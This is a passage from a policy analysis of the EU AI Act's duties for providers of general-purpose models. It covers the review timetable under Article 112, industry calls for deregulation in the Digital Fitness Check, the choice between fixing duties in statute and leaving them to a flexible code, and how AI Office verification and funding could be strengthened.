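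| By 2 August 2028 | Evaluation of the AI Office | Its powers and resources |
| By about 1 May 2029 | Last chance to stop the renewal of the Commission's delegated powers | Whether the Commission can update the compute threshold |
| By 2 August 2029 | Full review of the AI Act | Any part of the Act |
| By 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement | Who enforces the Act |

The Digital Fitness Check is a Commission review of how the EU's digital laws work together. According to IAPP (2026), it will "stress test" their coherence and relevance against the goals of competitiveness and fundamental rights, but its scope is still unclear. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026 with just under 200 submissions. Stieffatre, in *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital legislative arsenal*, expects the report in early 2027. The results should inform possible further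 simplification, according to data.europa.eu (2026).

Large technology companies have used the consultation to make a broad case against regulation. Meta (2026) called Europe's regulatory framework a primary cause of the region's digital decline, citing a fall in Europe's share of the market value of the technology, media and telecoms sector from 30% in 2000 to 7%. That fall is weak evidence about the effects of Article 55, because nearly all of it must have happened before the article's duties began in August 2025.

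CCIA Europe (2026), a trade group for technology companies, asked for "proportionate" implementation of the AI Act, a moratorium on new regulation, and compulsory impact assessments for late changes to legislation. Such assessments might have slowed the addition of the chapter on general-purpose models, which was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. If applied consistently, they would also slow late amendments that remove safeguards.

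The Commission plans more simplification. In its 2027 programme, it promises to look for opportunities to simplify digital law and to propose a "broader digital transformation package", but it doesn't name the duties that might change. Svenskt Näringsliv's *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, a statement from Sweden's main business federation, welcomed the plan. Virkkunen plans a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. ECO News' *Releasing the handbrake on Europe’s growth*, an opinion piece written on the Commission's behalf, promises a review of all EU law by the end of 2029.

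These plans may achieve less than promised. Stan reports that business representatives complain the EU is "hardwired" to make rules and poor at removing them. If that is right, the wording of Article 55 is fairly safe, but companies that want lighter duties have more reason to seek them in the code and in enforcement. The code's review is their most immediate opportunity because it needs no vote in Parliament and outside evaluation depends entirely on the code.

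### What Article 112 schedules

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the Act at fixed intervals, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. This review favours strengthening the Office, because the article doesn't require the Commission to assess whether the Office has too much power.

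The full review, due by August 2029 and every four years after that, could strengthen or weaken the rules. The Commission must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix shortcomings in enforcement, and it can attach a proposal to amend the Act. An agency outside the Commission would separate the people who enforce the duties from those who propose to simplify them. But it would take years to set up and might start with less money and expertise than the AI Office has now.

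Some of the evidence the article calls for could bias the result. The reports due in 2028 must specifically address the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states impose, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. They don't have to include counts of incidents or near misses involving frontier models. If nobody collects those figures, legislators could have good data on the Act's burdens but little on its benefits. The Commission must take account of findings from other relevant bodies, so the scientific panel could supply the missing data.

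The Commission's power to change the compute threshold comes up for renewal in August 2029. Legislators might present a refusal to renew that power as protection against a higher threshold, but refusal would also keep the threshold fixed, so increasingly capable models would fall below it if training methods kept improving.

### Statute or flexible rules

Parliament and the Council could protect outside evaluation by writing it into Article 55. The code's drafters could then no longer remove it, companies that refused to sign the code would also have to comply, and Meta could no longer argue that this part of the code goes beyond the law. But legislators would have to reopen the article, and they might narrow another duty at the same time. That risk is probably lower since the break-ins of 2026, though it would rise again in a year with fewer incidents.

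The main argument against putting more in the statute is still that AI changes too quickly for a text that takes years to write. A duty that nobody can update is also the easiest kind to weaken through drift, because its opponents only have to wait for AI to change.

The risk that rules become obsolete is a good reason to keep methods and numbers out of the law, but not to leave out the duty itself. A duty to have independent evaluators test the most capable models before release will not become obsolete when testing methods improve, although a required list of tests would. Duties to report near misses and to protect the model against the attackers likely to target it would also last, provided the law doesn't fix details such as an attacker's budget at €1 million.

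The Omnibus bans systems that produce sexual abuse material. Under its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers therefore have to improve their filters as better ones appear, even if no new law is passed. Legislators could use this as a precedent for catastrophic risks, although an unacceptable level of help with a pathogen is much harder to define than an illegal image.

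The benefit of flexible rules also depends on who takes part when officials revise them. Some changes made during the code's drafting strengthened it and others weakened it, so flexible rules don't always become weaker. But providers can send specialists to every meeting, which most civil society groups can't do. One remedy is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, the Commission could keep its power to lower the compute threshold by delegated act but need a new law to raise it. Outdated models would then accumulate in the second tier, so the Commission would also need a quick way to exempt them.

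### Verification and funding

Independent verification would protect more duties than any change to the statute. If the AI Office regularly checked companies' claims, the scores for "hard to check" could fall by up to two points for risk assessment and security, and by one for the other three systemic-risk duties. Moving outside evaluation into Article 55 would lower that duty's score by up to two points but would not change the scores of the others.

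The AI Office "may" evaluate a model after consulting the Board, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. A stronger rule would require the Office to carry out a minimum number of evaluations each year and publish how many it did. Outsiders could then see when the Office was not enforcing the rules, which is otherwise very hard to prove. The minimum would need to be modest, because an office under pressure to reach it might choose easy models or run superficial tests.

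Verification could also create the defenders that these duties lack. Independent evaluators would have jobs to protect, and providers that pass strict checks would want their competitors to face the same ones. But evaluators that depend on providers for their income might defend easy, routine checks instead of demanding ones. This problem would be smaller if the AI Office appointed and paid some of the evaluators.

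Stronger enforcement requires money. The preamble to the Omnibus makes the AI Office's resources subject to the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission's report on whether the Office has enough resources is not due until August 2028, after the main spending decisions for the following years have been made. Supporters of stronger enforcement therefore need to make their case in 2027 rather than wait for the report.

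A fee on second-tier providers, similar to the one New York charges large developers, would make the Office less dependent on annual budget negotiations. If each of the 38 additional posts the Commission wanted for supervising AI products cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €5.7 million. Split among ten providers, that is €570,000 each, which no frontier developer would struggle to pay. Inflation would erode a fixed fee, so legislators would do better to link it to the number of models the Office has to supervise. They would also need to keep providers from influencing how the Office spends the money, for instance by setting the formula in the statute.
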